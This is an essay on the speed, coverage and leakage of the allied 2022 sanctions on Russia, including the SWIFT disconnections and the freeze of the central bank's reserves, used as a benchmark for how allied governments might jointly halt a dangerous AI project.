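# Allied Sanctions on Russia in 2022 as a Benchmark for Jointly Halting an AI Project

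## What the allies did in 2022 and why it bears on halting an AI project

On 24 February 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Within days the United States, the European Union and other states blocked the reserves Russia's central bank held in their jurisdictions. The EU also ordered SWIFT, the Belgium-based network through which banks send each other payment messages, to cut off seven Russian banks. The same states froze the property of Russian officials and businesspeople and restricted exports of advanced goods to Russia. These measures are economic sanctions, in which a government forbids the people and companies under its authority to deal with a target abroad, to change the target's conduct or limit its resources.

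Sanctions reach only as far as the authority of the governments that impose them, so a target can look for banks and suppliers elsewhere. A government that wanted to stop a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) project would face the same problem, since the developer could carry on in another country. The allies' 2022 sanctions on Russia are a useful benchmark because they were unusually fast and broad. In the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Russia Export Controls Communique* (2024), the export-control agencies of the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States described their joint effort as broader and quicker than any before it. They were judging their own work, but an outside observer, Viktor Szép, wrote a month into the war that the EU had moved faster than most people expected, in Verfassungsblog's *Unmatched Levels of Sanctions Coordination* (2022). The allies would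 probably struggle to do under worse conditions what they could not do in 2022.

### The coalition and its measures

The coalition's members varied from measure to measure. Its core was the G7 (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, France, Germany and Italy) and the 27 member states of the EU. The leaders of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and of every G7 country except Japan announced the main financial measures on 26 February in the Commission's *Joint Statement on further restrictive economic measures* (2022). Japan, Australia and Switzerland also froze Russian reserves, according to *Confiscation of immobilised Russian sovereign assets* (Caprile, Peters and Melo Almeida, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament.

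A larger group restricted exports. Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland joined in April 2022, bringing the number of US partners to 37, according to BIS's *Commerce Announces Addition of Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, and Switzerland* (2022). South Korea and New Zealand were already among them. The United States added Taiwan to its list in February 2023, according to BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 746* (2024). That brought the group to 39 members, including the United States, which matches BIS's count later that year (BIS, 2023). Most of the world's states, including China and India, stayed out. "Third country" here means a state that neither imposes the sanctions nor is their target.

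The coalition used four kinds of measure:

- The reserve freeze barred Russia's central bank from using assets in coalition states. Caprile and her co-authors put the amount in the EU at about €210 billion and the worldwide total at nearly €300 billion.
- The SWIFT disconnections cut selected Russian banks off from the network, first in March 2022 and again in June.
- Asset freezes on named persons blocked the bank accounts, company shares, houses and yachts of people and firms that each government put on a list. A transatlantic task force was to help find them.
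- Export controls required a licence for shipments to Russia of goods useful for its war, such as microelectronics and computer-controlled machine tools.

The members' bans overlapped but differed. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS) gives examples in its *Timeline of EU, US and G7 sanctions against Russia since February 2022*. The United States prohibited all new investment in Russia, whereas the EU prohibited it only in mining, quarrying and energy. The United States also stopped importing Russian oil, coal and liquefied gas, while the EU kept buying Russian gas, but in shrinking amounts. Their lists of sanctioned persons also differed.

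### Reserves, payment messages and freezes

Foreign exchange reserves are the securities and deposits in foreign currencies that a central bank holds, usually government bonds of advanced economies and balances at global banks. Brookings' *Why do the US and its allies want to seize Russian reserves* (2024) explains that central banks use them to make international payments and manage the exchange rate. Marketplace's *How sanctions will prevent Russia from using its $600 billion-plus rainy day* (2022), a radio report from the first Monday of the war, described Russia's reserves of more than $600 billion as a rainy-day fund. When the rouble falls, Russia's central bank would normally sell some of its foreign bonds for dollars or euros and buy roubles with the proceeds. Foreign institutions have to carry out the sale, and the freeze forbade them to. The $600 billion figure includes gold, which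 the freeze could not reach because Russia keeps it at home.

SWIFT, a cooperative founded in 1973 and owned by its member institutions, carries payment instructions rather than money among more than 11,000 banks and other organisations in over 200 countries and territories. The Dutch central bank's *Five questions about SWIFT* (2022) compares a disconnected bank to an email address that does not exist, because messages to it never arrive. Such a bank keeps its funds and customers but loses the ordinary way of telling foreign banks whom to pay. SWIFT says that it has no authority to make sanctions decisions and that, as a Belgian company, it is bound by EU regulations. The order to disconnect Russian banks therefore had to come from the EU, whatever Washington or London wanted.

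A freeze, which officials also call immobilisation, forbids anyone to move or use an asset but leaves its ownership unchanged. Confiscation permanently takes ownership away. The European Commission's guidance to companies, *Asset freeze and prohibition to make funds and economic resources available* (2023), treats freezes as temporary and not as expropriation. A sanctioned shareholder of an EU bank keeps the shares but may not vote with them. A sanctioned employee of an EU firm may stay in the job, but the employer has to pay the salary into a frozen account.

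The difference between freezing and confiscating matters legally when the property belongs to a state, because customary international law gives state property strong immunity. A state may answer another's breach of law with countermeasures, which would otherwise be unlawful, but on the usual view these have to be temporary and reversible. A freeze can meet that condition. Opponents of confiscation argue that it cannot, while a growing number of lawyers defend it as a lawful collective response to aggression. Caprile and colleagues found no clear precedent to settle the matter.

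### Who had to act

The US president can impose sanctions by executive order, without a vote in Congress. A suitable order, Executive Order 14024, had been in place since 15 April 2021, ten months before the invasion, according to a notice of *OFAC directive 1a under executive order 14024*. On 28 February 2022 the Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), used the order to forbid Americans and American companies any transaction with Russia's central bank, as the Treasury announced in *Treasury Prohibits Transactions with Central Bank of Russia and Imposes Sanctions* (2022). The ban immobilised whatever the central bank held in the United States or with US persons anywhere in the world.

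The EU needed the consent of all 27 governments to impose sanctions. The Council of the EU's *How the EU adopts and reviews sanctions* describes the process. The High Representative, who runs the EU's foreign policy, proposes the sanctions. Working parties of national officials examine the proposal, the member states' ambassadors agree on the text, and the Council, in which the governments sit, adopts a decision unanimously. A regulation then turns the financial parts into law that binds every person and company in the EU. The decision and the regulation usually enter into force on the day they are adopted. The treaties require only a qualified majority for the regulation, meaning a large majority of states weighted by population. Verfassungsblog's *EU Sanctions and the Mirage of Unanimity* (2025) criticises the habit of merging the two steps, which lets a single veto block both. This risk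 was already familiar in 2022, because one member state had held up EU sanctions after the 2020 Belarusian presidential election while the United Kingdom went ahead with its own.

States outside the EU wrote the measures into their own law. The Swiss government decided on 28 February to adopt the EU's first two sanctions packages, according to *Switzerland adopts EU sanctions against Russia* (2022), a release from SECO, the country's economic affairs secretariat. On 4 March it rewrote its sanctions ordinance to add later ones. Law360's *Switzerland Follows EU's Russia Sanctions And SWIFT Ban* reported that the new rules, which covered SWIFT and dealings with Russia's central bank, were due to take effect at 6 p.m. that day. Japan used its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act for the sanctions it announced on 1 and 3 March, according to the law firm White & Case's client note *Japan Imposes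 Additional Sanctions Against Russia*.

Each state thus enacted its own parallel measure rather than enforcing another's order. Most of the reserves in the EU sat at Euroclear in Brussels, a central securities depository, which holds securities and the cash they yield for other institutions. An EU regulation required Euroclear to block them. The American directive would not have been enough, because it was addressed to US persons. The allies coordinated their measures through diplomacy. Verfassungsblog's account of the first month stresses that no legal framework governs sanctions cooperation between the EU and the United States, and that most of it happens informally and behind closed doors.

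Export controls came closest to an exception. Under its foreign direct product rules, the United States claims authority over certain goods that companies make abroad with American technology. BIS exempted countries that applied similar controls under their own laws, so a government could spare its companies the American licensing rules by passing its own. This presumably gave some governments another reason to join.

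The main dates are these:

- 24 February 2022: Russia begins its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.
- 26 February: Western leaders commit themselves to the SWIFT disconnections and to restrictions on the central bank.
- 27–28 February: The EU, and then the United States, block the central bank's reserves.
- 2 March: The Council of the EU decides to cut seven Russian banks from SWIFT, as Stamegna and Boehm (2022), in *Russia’s war on Ukraine*, reported.
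- 12 March: SWIFT disconnects the seven banks, a date given in Banque de France's *SWIFT, a key player at the heart of financial transactions* (2022).
- 8 April: The number of US partners in export controls reaches 37.
- October 2024: The G7 agree on loans of $50 billion to Ukraine, which income from the frozen reserves will repay.
- 12 December 2025: The EU moves the reserve freeze to a legal basis that allows a majority vote. Until then, as SIEPS, a Swedish institute for European policy, explains, all 27 governments had to renew it every six months.

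### The same problem with an AI project

Training and running a large AI model takes compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips, mainly in data centres. Training produces the model weights, a very long set of numbers that anyone with access can copy as a file. A government that judges a project too dangerous might issue a halt order, telling the developer to stop training or running the model. The order works much like an asset freeze, since the developer keeps its chips and weights but loses the use of them. The developer, or some of its staff, could still send the weights to another country, rent compute there and carry on. The first government may still be able to punish its own nationals and companies, but it cannot normally command the foreign owner of a foreign data centre. The halt therefore holds only if the second state acts too, along with any other state to which the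 project might move. The evidence from the Russian sanctions can only support an inference about whether allied governments could do that in time and in enough places, because the officials and scholars who documented the sanctions were not writing about AI.

### How to measure the record

We can measure the speed of a sanction by its decision time, from the triggering event to political agreement on a measure, and its effective time, from the same event until the measure legally binds those who must carry it out. The two can differ widely even when one government acts alone. On 24 February, the day of the invasion, OFAC issued a directive restricting the accounts that certain foreign banks hold with American ones, but its prohibitions took effect on 26 March (Federal Register, 2022). The decision time was less than a day and the effective time was thirty days. Japan likewise announced in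 early March that it would freeze the assets of four more Russian banks from 2 April (Kihara and Kajimoto, 2022). Advance notice like this gives a target time to move assets before the measure takes effect.

Coverage is the share of the target's assets or supplies that the coalition has identified and that lies within its legal reach. Gold in Russian vaults does not count because it is outside that reach. A villa in France that a sanctioned businessman owns through shell companies is within reach, but it does not count until an investigator identifies him as the owner.

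Leakage is the part of the blocked flow that reaches the target by another route. For example, a European manufacturer stops selling chips to Russia, but a trading company in a third country buys the chips and resells them there. According to BIS, by February 2024 the United States had cut off more than 200 companies in third countries from American exports for passing on goods in this way. Some leakage is legal, because a state that never joined the sanctions may let its firms sell Russia their own products. Circumvention is leakage that breaks the rules or deliberately defeats them. The European Commission's *The Commission proposes rules on freezing and confiscating assets of oligarchs* (2022) mentions owners who sail a yacht into international waters or sign property over to someone who is not on the sanctions list.

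Trade that the coalition chose to leave open is not leakage, but it can matter more. The United States banned dealings with Russia's central bank but licensed certain energy transactions. Patrick Honohan, a former governor of Ireland's central bank, told Marketplace at the time that oil and gas revenue mattered more than the reserves and would keep Russia going.

Decision time, effective time, coverage and leakage describe how quickly the coalition imposed its sanctions in 2022 and how tight they were. The last measure is durability, or how long the members keep their sanctions in force and coordinated. Durability matters at least as much for halting an AI project as for sanctioning a central bank. Model weights do not wear out in storage, so a developer that waits for one government to drop out can resume where it stopped.

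## The SWIFT disconnection, from three months of planning to legal effect

Western leaders announced on 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's invasion of Ukraine began, that Russian banks would be disconnected from SWIFT. SWIFT disconnected seven banks on 12 March, sixteen days after the invasion began. But American and European officials had been discussing sanctions since the previous November, so the allies' response took much longer if those months are counted.

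### Planning from November 2021

A group of US officials began drafting sanctions in October 2021, after classified intelligence showed Russian forces gathering around Ukraine, according to Mattingly's *Inside the months of work that allowed the US and its allies*, a CNN report from the first days of the war. By mid-November the White House and the Treasury, State and Commerce Departments were trying to win over allies. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Unprecedented coordination from late November set the stage for aggressive sanctions* (March 2022), Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen met intelligence, defence and diplomatic officials in the White House Situation Room shortly before Thanksgiving (25 November). They concluded that Russia might be preparing to invade, and Yellen said she would urge her counterparts abroad to prepare an economic response. In the Financial Times' *The New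 Era of Financial Warfare* (2022), it was President Joe Biden who asked Yellen to draw up plans for responding to an invasion.

Daleep Singh, Biden's deputy national security adviser for international economics, and Björn Seibert, head of European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's office, then handled most of the transatlantic work. They began talking about sanctions in December. A senior State Department official told the Financial Times that, until the invasion, top US officials spent an average of 10 to 15 hours a week on secure calls and video conferences with the EU and its member states. That comes to 130 to 195 hours over the thirteen weeks from Thanksgiving to 24 February.

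The EU does not usually run sanctions from its president's office, but it did this time because of its experience with Belarus. One government had held up the EU's Belarus sanctions in 2020, and according to the Financial Times, countries had also sought exemptions for their own industries, which left the sanctions much weaker. The EU was desperate not to repeat this, so Seibert coordinated the Russian package himself. An EU diplomat told the newspaper that nobody else on the European side had the full picture.

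Seibert met national representatives in groups of four or five to limit leaks, and called the meetings "confessionals". According to the WSJ, he used them to find out which exports each country could give up and where it expected legal or political trouble. Some of the representatives still doubted that Russia would invade. Governments presumably also found it harder to trade exemptions in small groups than they would have with all 27 in the room.

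Singh and Seibert concentrated on sanctions against state-owned banks and on export controls. Many EU officials hesitated over the controls because Europe had more to lose. The EU sold Russia about $100 billion of goods in 2021, while direct American exports were less than $10 billion. Every member state also had to take part, since a Russian buyer could otherwise route a controlled product through a country that did not control it. Even translating the American export codes into European ones took EU specialists three days.

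In the first week of February a small US team visited the United Kingdom, France, Belgium and Germany to settle the details. Meetings that month often ran for six hours, Boak (2022) reported in the Associated Press article *When the body bags are coming out of Ukraine*. When the talks stalled, the negotiators put Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on the phone. She told the other governments that they could refuse now but would not want to be holdouts once people were dying. By Raimondo's account, they all agreed to the export controls before the invasion.

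The allies agreed only on what to do if Russia attacked. In January, a bipartisan group of US senators proposed imposing sanctions at once, but the White House resisted because it feared losing the allies. Singh defended that choice in his speech *Hollow Myths and Harsh Realities* (2024), arguing that early sanctions would have broken the coalition's unity and given President Vladimir Putin a pretext.

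Nearly all of this comes from officials who took part and had reason to stress how well they had prepared. They differ by a few weeks on when the work began, but the three news reports all date the first approaches to allies to November. Some of the activity was also visible at the time. Viktor Szép noted on Verfassungsblog that the United States and the EU had been publicly threatening Russia with economic consequences since late 2021, and that US Secretary of State Antony Blinken joined EU foreign ministers at their January meetings.

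### From refusal to agreement in two days

Western countries threatened to cut Russia off from SWIFT after it annexed Crimea in 2014, according to the law firm note DLA Piper's *SWIFT and the Ukraine conflict* (2022), but then dropped the idea. In September 2021, before the military alarm, the European Parliament asked the EU to consider it as a deterrent, according to Stamegna and Boehm. The Financial Times reports that the allied planners spent more time on which banks to disconnect than on the central bank's reserves. They still had no agreement to use the measure. European governments balked, and the US Treasury turned to other ways of cutting Russia's biggest banks off from Western finance.

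On 24 February EU leaders met in Brussels and quickly approved the export controls and restrictions on Russian banks. The United States sanctioned Sberbank and VTB, Russia's two largest banks. Neither the EU nor the United States cut Russian banks off from SWIFT. Asked why, Biden said disconnection was always an option but "that's not the position that the rest of Europe wishes to take", as Fortune (2022) reported that day. US officials told Mattingly they had left SWIFT out partly to placate European allies, many of whom used it to pay for Russian fuel.

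Germany had the EU's largest trade with Russia and got 55 per cent of its gas imports from there, compared with 40 per cent for the EU as a whole. The German finance minister, Christian Lindner, warned on television of a high risk that Germany would no longer receive gas or raw materials, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany opposes Russia's cutoff from SWIFT banking over energy access concerns*. Chancellor Olaf Scholz wanted to keep the SWIFT cut-off in reserve for a later round of sanctions. Austria's chancellor, Karl Nehammer, quoted by DLA Piper, objected instead that it would hurt the EU more than Russia, which would switch to its own payment system and then to Chinese ones. *Anger explodes at Germany, Italy, and Hungary over Europe's failure* (Meyer, 2022) reported that by the morning of 25 February there was widespread anger at the countries blocking the measure.

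The remaining EU opponents dropped their opposition within a day. On Saturday 26 February the Italian prime minister, Mario Draghi, and the Hungarian prime minister, Viktor Orbán, signalled their support, which left Germany as the last EU country opposed, according to The Business Standard's *Germany in favour of 'targeted and functional' SWIFT curbs on Russia*. Later that day the German foreign and economy ministers said they now favoured a "targeted and functional" restriction that would limit collateral damage. Cyprus Mail's *Germany softens stance on curbing Russian access to SWIFT* (2022) notes that Germany had until then insisted on weighing the economic consequences first.

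In the joint statement, released the same day, the leaders promised to remove "selected Russian banks" from SWIFT and to carry out this and their other measures within days. The German broadcaster DW called the decision to remove only selected banks an apparent concession to Berlin.

Officials on both sides of the Atlantic attribute the change to the war itself, and especially to a video call on the evening of 24 February in which Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, told EU leaders that they might not see him alive again. Singh said in 2024 that even as Russian tanks rolled in it was "no sure thing" that the partners would agree to severe sanctions, and that Zelensky's address made the difference. A State Department official told the Financial Times that another reason was Germany's decision to scrap Nord Stream 2, a new gas pipeline from Russia, because it showed other Europeans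 that they too would have to make sacrifices. Axios' *Western allies agree to expel some Russian banks from SWIFT payments system* also mentions public pressure and days of intensive meetings. These explanations are compatible, and none has much to do with the planning.

The leaders had agreed to disconnect banks from SWIFT but had not chosen which ones. A US official told reporters that evening that the EU would settle the list and would look first at banks already under sanctions, according to the White House transcript *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official* (2022). Two days later there was still no full list, according to *The West strikes a blow at the Russian economy* (2022) from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW), a Polish research institute. Negotiators had spent months discussing which banks to disconnect, but they evidently could not finish the list until they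 knew what Germany would accept.

### Why SWIFT waited for a regulation

The leaders' joint statement promised to disconnect the banks, but it was not yet a legal instruction. SWIFT responded that it would disconnect them "once we receive legal instruction to do so", according to Banking Exchange's *SWIFT engages with global leaders to restrict Russian banks*.

Swift had practical reasons to insist on a binding rule. Its shareholders are about 2,400 financial institutions around the world, and their governments disagree about whom to sanction. Its by-laws, which DLA Piper quotes, let the board suspend or expel a shareholder only on certain grounds, such as breaking the rules or becoming subject to regulations that affect its shareholding. A binding rule gave the board such a ground, so it didn't have to take sides.

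The disconnection had a precedent in March 2012, when an EU regulation barred SWIFT from serving sanctioned Iranian banks and SWIFT disconnected them. The US official on the press call referred to the 2022 plan as "the Iran model". In November 2018, however, SWIFT suspended certain Iranian banks on its own authority, citing the stability of the global financial system. The United States had left the nuclear agreement with Iran that year and was imposing secondary sanctions on European firms, penalising them for dealing with sanctioned parties. American pressure may therefore be able to get SWIFT to disconnect banks without an EU order, but nobody needed to test this in 2022 because the EU was willing to give one.

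The Council of the European Union adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/345* (2022) on 1 March and published it on 2 March, when it entered into force. From 12 March, its central article prohibits providing "specialised financial messaging services" to seven listed banks: Bank Otkritie, Novikombank, Promsvyazbank, Bank Rossiya, Sovcombank, VEB and VTB. The ban also covers any company established in Russia that a listed bank owns by more than 50 per cent. The article does not mention SWIFT. The regulation also forbids anyone to knowingly and intentionally help get round the ban, for instance by standing in for a listed bank.

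The European Commission explained the ten days between publication and disconnection in its press release *Ukraine* (2022). SWIFT and other operators needed a short transition to carry out the measure, and the Commission wanted to limit the harm to European businesses and markets. A bank in Frankfurt with a transfer from VTB in progress had to find out what would happen to the payment. In May, DLA Piper still described the treatment of such payments as uncertain.

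The delay also gave the seven banks and their customers ten days' notice, which they could use to collect what they were owed or move business to a Russian bank that would stay connected. The notice weakened the ban somewhat, but it did not let the banks escape, because a bank cannot take its SWIFT connection elsewhere. The allies would not have accepted such notice for the central bank's reserves, which Russia could have moved in that time.

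Some of the effect also came before the disconnection was legally in force. The US official predicted on 26 February that the announcement alone would discourage dealings with Russian banks, and several American banks had already restricted their Russian business. On the day of the announcement Russians withdrew close to a trillion roubles, 6.5 per cent of the monetary base, according to DLA Piper. The other sanctions of that week probably caused many of those withdrawals.

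### The banks that handled energy payments

Europe wanted to keep paying for Russian oil and gas, and the US official described two ways to allow this. Over the weekend of 26 and 27 February, officials were asking SWIFT whether its messages marked energy payments. If they did, the ban could exempt those payments and block the rest. Otherwise, the EU could exempt the banks that handled most of the energy trade.

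The EU let Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and Gazprombank stay on SWIFT because they were the main counterparties for oil and gas payments, as Stamegna and Boehm explain. This exemption was very wide, because a bank on SWIFT can send messages about any payment. Sberbank could go on serving customers who had nothing to do with energy, as far as other sanctions allowed. Business from the seven disconnected banks could also move there.

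EU countries kept paying Russia for energy. By 17 March, three weeks into the war, they had paid more than €13.3 billion for oil, gas and coal, or more than €600 million a day, according to a group of economists whom Boak cites. A European diplomat who had taken part in the talks told Mattingly that leaving energy largely alone was the only way to keep the West together. The diplomat was defending the result. Still, Germany had opposed any disconnection until that Saturday, and there is little sign that it would have accepted one that stopped its gas payments.

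Sberbank kept its connection for another three months. On 4 May von der Leyen announced that the EU would disconnect it, along with Credit Bank of Moscow and the Russian Agricultural Bank. Gazprombank was not on that list either. The Council published the regulation on 3 June. According to its statement to users (Swift, 2022), SWIFT disconnected the named banks on 14 June, 110 days into the war. If the EU could do without Sberbank in June, it may have needed fewer connected banks for its energy payments than it assumed in March, or it may have used the time to rearrange those payments.

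The EU added more banks in March and July 2025. In July 2026 it disconnected another 33 in its 21st sanctions package, according to Finance.ua's Ukrainian-language report *ЄС відключив 33 російські банки від SWIFT у межах нового пакета санкцій*. By then its sanctions covered nearly all major Russian banks, according to the EU diplomatic service's notice *The EU extends sanctions to nearly all major Russian banks* (EEAS, 2026). On 23 November 2026 von der Leyen presented a 22nd package that would extend a wider transaction ban to some 60 banks and remove them all from SWIFT, as Anadolu's *European Commission presents latest sanctions package against Russia* (2026) reported. The first seven banks had taken sixteen days to disconnect, and the Commission was still proposing more over four and a half years later.

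### What a messaging ban stops

The ban stopped the seven banks' SWIFT messages, but money moves through separate settlement systems, such as TARGET2, which settled large payments in euros. A disconnected bank can still send instructions by telephone, fax or email, though this is slower and more expensive, and the receiving bank has to check that each instruction is genuine. The ban's effect therefore depended heavily on banks it did not bind. The White House official expected most foreign banks to stop dealing with the disconnected ones rather than go to this trouble.

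Russia also had its own messaging network, the SPFS, which its central bank began building after the threats of 2014. It had about 400 users in 2022, nearly all in Russia. At the end of 2020 it connected only 23 foreign banks, in countries including Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Switzerland. China's CIPS, which clears and settles payments in yuan, was larger, with 75 direct and 1,205 indirect participants in January 2022. Nehammer was right that substitutes existed, but DLA Piper did not consider the SPFS a viable replacement and expected every alternative to be slower or costlier than SWIFT.

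The ban also had a legal gap because it applied only to companies that provide messaging services. A European bank that received a payment instruction from a disconnected bank by fax did not break the ban, although an asset freeze or another sanction might still forbid the payment. The EU closed the gap in July 2025, more than three years after the first disconnections, by turning the messaging ban into a transaction ban. Since then, as Swift explains, no EU operator may enter into any business or financial transaction with the listed banks.

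Some banks faced sanctions heavier than disconnection from SWIFT, which the press called the "nuclear option". The United States had blocked VTB on the first day of the war, which froze its American assets and ended its business with Americans. Losing SWIFT as well mattered mainly for VTB's dealings with the rest of the world.

### Sixteen days or 107

Von der Leyen said on 2 March that the EU had adopted its sanctions "at the speed of light". The table shows the time to the SWIFT ban counted both from the invasion and from Thanksgiving 2021, just after Yellen's meeting in the Situation Room.

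| Step | Date | Days since previous step | Days since invasion | Days since 25 November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion; first sanctions, without SWIFT | 24 February 2022 | 91 | 0 | 91 |
| Joint statement | 26 February | 2 | 2 | 93 |
| Council adopts the regulation | 1 March | 3 | 5 | 96 |
| Regulation published and in force | 2 March | 1 | 6 | 97 |
| Ban applies; SWIFT disconnects seven banks | 12 March | 10 | 16 | 107 |

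By the second count, the measure took nearly seven times as long. Starting that count in mid-November, when US officials were already rallying allies according to Mattingly, would add about ten days.

The longer figure overstates how much time the allies needed. They spent part of it waiting for Russia to act, and would have had longer if Putin had attacked in April. They also spent much of the winter on export controls and other bank sanctions, and had still not agreed on SWIFT when Russia invaded. But the shorter figure depends on earlier preparation. By 24 February, Singh and Seibert had been in regular contact for at least two months, the governments knew one another's sensitivities, and the export controls were ready. Yellen's deputy, Wally Adeyemo, told the WSJ that "we kind of understood what plays we were going to call".

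Preparation seems to have produced an agreement on export controls before the war, but only a set of options on SWIFT. Governments consented to the SWIFT disconnection only after the invasion. US officials first proposed the reserve freeze to the allies after the war had begun, and got agreement in two days. So the allies could decide quickly on something they had not negotiated beforehand, though they relied on channels that three months of talks had built. Nobody can say how they would have managed without those channels. An AI emergency might come with no such warning, and sixteen days would be an optimistic estimate for allies who had never discussed a joint halt.

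The later disconnections help to separate the time needed for political agreement from the time needed to carry it out. SWIFT cut off three Belarusian banks on 20 March 2022, eleven days after the Council adopted the rule, and the June group eleven days after publication. The first disconnection, also in March, took ten days, so the technical step took about the same time in all three cases. The political step varied much more. The EU took four days to get from von der Leyen's announcement to a published rule in the first week of the war, but thirty days for the June group, even though it then had a precedent from the same war and only had to amend an existing regulation.

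## The central bank freeze, agreed and in force within four days

The allies had argued about SWIFT all winter, but they agreed to freeze the reserves of Russia's central bank in the first three days of the war. Nobody had sanctioned the central bank of a G20 country in this way before, according to Department of Finance Canada's *Canada and G7 partners prohibit Russian Central Bank transactions* (2022). Ferrari Minesso, Krahnke and colleagues collected 117 cases of sanctions on central bank assets since 1914 in *Seizing central bank assets?* (2025), and note that observers see no parallel for this one's speed and size. The freeze is therefore close to the best that allies have managed.

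### From Thursday to Monday

A few hours after Russian tanks entered Ukraine on Thursday 24 February, Chrystia Freeland, Canada's finance minister, sent the US Treasury and State Department a written plan for punishing the Russian central bank, a Western official told the Financial Times. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau raised the idea that day at an emergency meeting of G7 leaders. In Brussels that night, Mario Draghi put it to the other EU leaders. He argued that unless the allies froze Russia's reserves, Russia would use them to soften the effect of every other sanction. Draghi may have been more persuasive because Italy bought a lot of Russian gas and had often hesitated over sanctions.

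By Friday the sanctions the allies had prepared for the first day of an invasion already looked too weak. Edward Fishman, a former State Department official, writes in *Chokepoints*, his history of American economic warfare, that hundreds of thousands of Europeans were protesting in the streets. Daleep Singh's European counterparts assured him that their governments would sanction the central bank if the White House was ready to do the same.

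Ursula von der Leyen spent Saturday telephoning Western governments. The remaining obstacle was Janet Yellen, who was still going through the details. According to Fishman, she also had a more serious concern, that the freeze would discourage other countries from holding their reserves in dollars and so raise US borrowing costs. The Europeans worried that Russia would find out about the plan while they waited for her.

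Draghi then telephoned Yellen. He had run the European Central Bank and she had chaired the US Federal Reserve, so they knew each other well, and by the evening they had a deal. The Financial Times reports that von der Leyen asked him to make the call. Jordan Schneider, in *American Power in the Age of Economic Warfare*, an interview with Fishman, credits the call to Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, who needed Yellen's support because Biden would not act without it. Yellen's doubts alone had held up the whole coalition for part of a day.

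The leaders announced the freeze at 5 p.m. in Washington (11 p.m. in Brussels), according to The Japan Times. They had agreed on the aim but not on the legal means. When reporters asked that evening whether the United States would freeze the central bank's assets or take a weaker measure, a White House official said the government was "still finalizing the specific execution modality".

Japan joined on Sunday, according to US Trade Monitor's *Western countries pledge sanctions related to SWIFT & Russia's Central Bank* (2022). The EU adopted its ban overnight and published it on Monday 28 February. Canada's ban took effect the same day. In Washington, officials told reporters at 7:04 a.m. that an American ban would apply immediately, before US markets opened.

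The talks had surprised the British. Treasury officials in London worked through the weekend to settle the details before the markets there opened at 7 a.m. on Monday, but did not quite finish in time. The UK government's *UK Statement on Further Economic Sanctions*, published that day, announced only an intention to prohibit transactions. A minister signed *The Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) (Amendment) (No. 5) Regulations 2022* at 11:30 a.m. on Tuesday, and they came into force at 5 p.m.

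London therefore traded for most of two days without a British ban. This probably made little difference, because the chancellor and the governor of the Bank of England had both publicly backed the measure, and a bank would have been reckless to take a Russian order on Monday morning. But the ban took four days to take effect in the United States, the EU and Canada, and five in the United Kingdom, which had one of the largest financial centres in the coalition.

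### What the bans prohibit

The American ban is Directive 4 under Executive Order 14024. The EU's is in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/334* (2022), which also closed EU airspace to Russian aircraft. The four texts cover slightly different ground:

| Issuer | In force | Who must obey | What they may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 28 February | US persons, wherever they are | Take part in any transaction involving the central bank, the National Wealth Fund or the finance ministry |
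| EU | 28 February | Everyone under EU jurisdiction | Carry out transactions related to managing the central bank's reserves or assets |
| Canada | 28 February | Canadian financial institutions | Take part in any transaction with the central bank |
| United Kingdom | 1 March, 5 p.m. | Everyone bound by UK sanctions law | Provide financial services for managing the reserves or assets of the same three Russian bodies |

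These bans apply to institutions in the coalition, as Ferrari Minesso and colleagues point out, and none requires Russia to do anything. A bank in New York, for example, must refuse if the Russian central bank tells it to sell a bond or send money.

The sanctions were written to stop Russia from using a front, but they also allowed exceptions. The EU ban extends to anyone who acts on the central bank's behalf or at its direction, and Directive 4, as printed in the Federal Register, also forbids transactions meant to evade it. An EU member state may authorise a transaction that is strictly necessary for financial stability, provided it immediately tells the others. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury, the American licence for certain energy transactions dates from the same day as the ban. The British Treasury may grant a licence to deal with "an extraordinary situation", a term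 that could cover almost anything. Allowing exceptions was sensible because the British government had not assessed the impact of the new rules.

In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2022), held that Monday morning, an official said that nobody anywhere could now transact with the Russian central bank in dollars. That went further than the directive, which binds only US persons. But it was close to true in practice, because a bank in Dubai that moves dollars often needs an American bank to complete the payment. The claim would not have been true of euros, pounds or yen, so the United States needed its allies to block transactions in those currencies.

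All four governments could write their bans quickly because they already had sanctions law on Russia. The EU added three paragraphs to an article of a 2014 regulation. The UK added one prohibition, with its licensing rules, to its 2019 regulations. Canada used its existing Russia regulations, and the American directive needed only the signature of OFAC's director.

The measures still show signs of haste. The Council summarised the decision behind its regulation as a ban on any transactions with the central bank, which is broader than the regulation. On 9 March it replaced the decision's wording with the regulation's, according to a table of EU sanctions from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs (2022). The original Directive 4 did not require American institutions to report what they held. OFAC's *Directive 4 (as Amended) Under Executive Order 14024* added that duty in 2023, with the first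 reports due on 18 June, almost sixteen months after the freeze.

### How much the allies improvised

Participants disagree about where the idea for the freeze came from, and their disagreement matters for judging how much allies can do without preparation.

According to the Financial Times, the freeze had not been a priority before the war, and Canada proposed it after the invasion began. Fishman likewise writes that the option was so extreme that no one on either side of the Atlantic had vetted it thoroughly. If these accounts are right, several governments negotiated a half-formed idea and turned it into law in four days.

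Two senior US officials told Boak that the administration had the option earlier but did not show it to the allies, because Russia might have moved its money. The administration presented it once the war had begun, and the Europeans agreed almost immediately. The Japan Times similarly describes a plan that Sullivan's team kept to itself for fear that Russian intelligence would discover it. According to these accounts, the Americans had designed the freeze in advance and had to improvise only when getting the allies' consent.

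The officials on Monday's press call claimed the most preparation. They described months of planning "across our respective governments", including discussions of this very action. This is hard to believe of the allies. British officials would not have needed to work all weekend on a measure they had helped to plan, and the White House itself could not say on Saturday which legal form the American ban would take. The officials also had an interest in looking ready.

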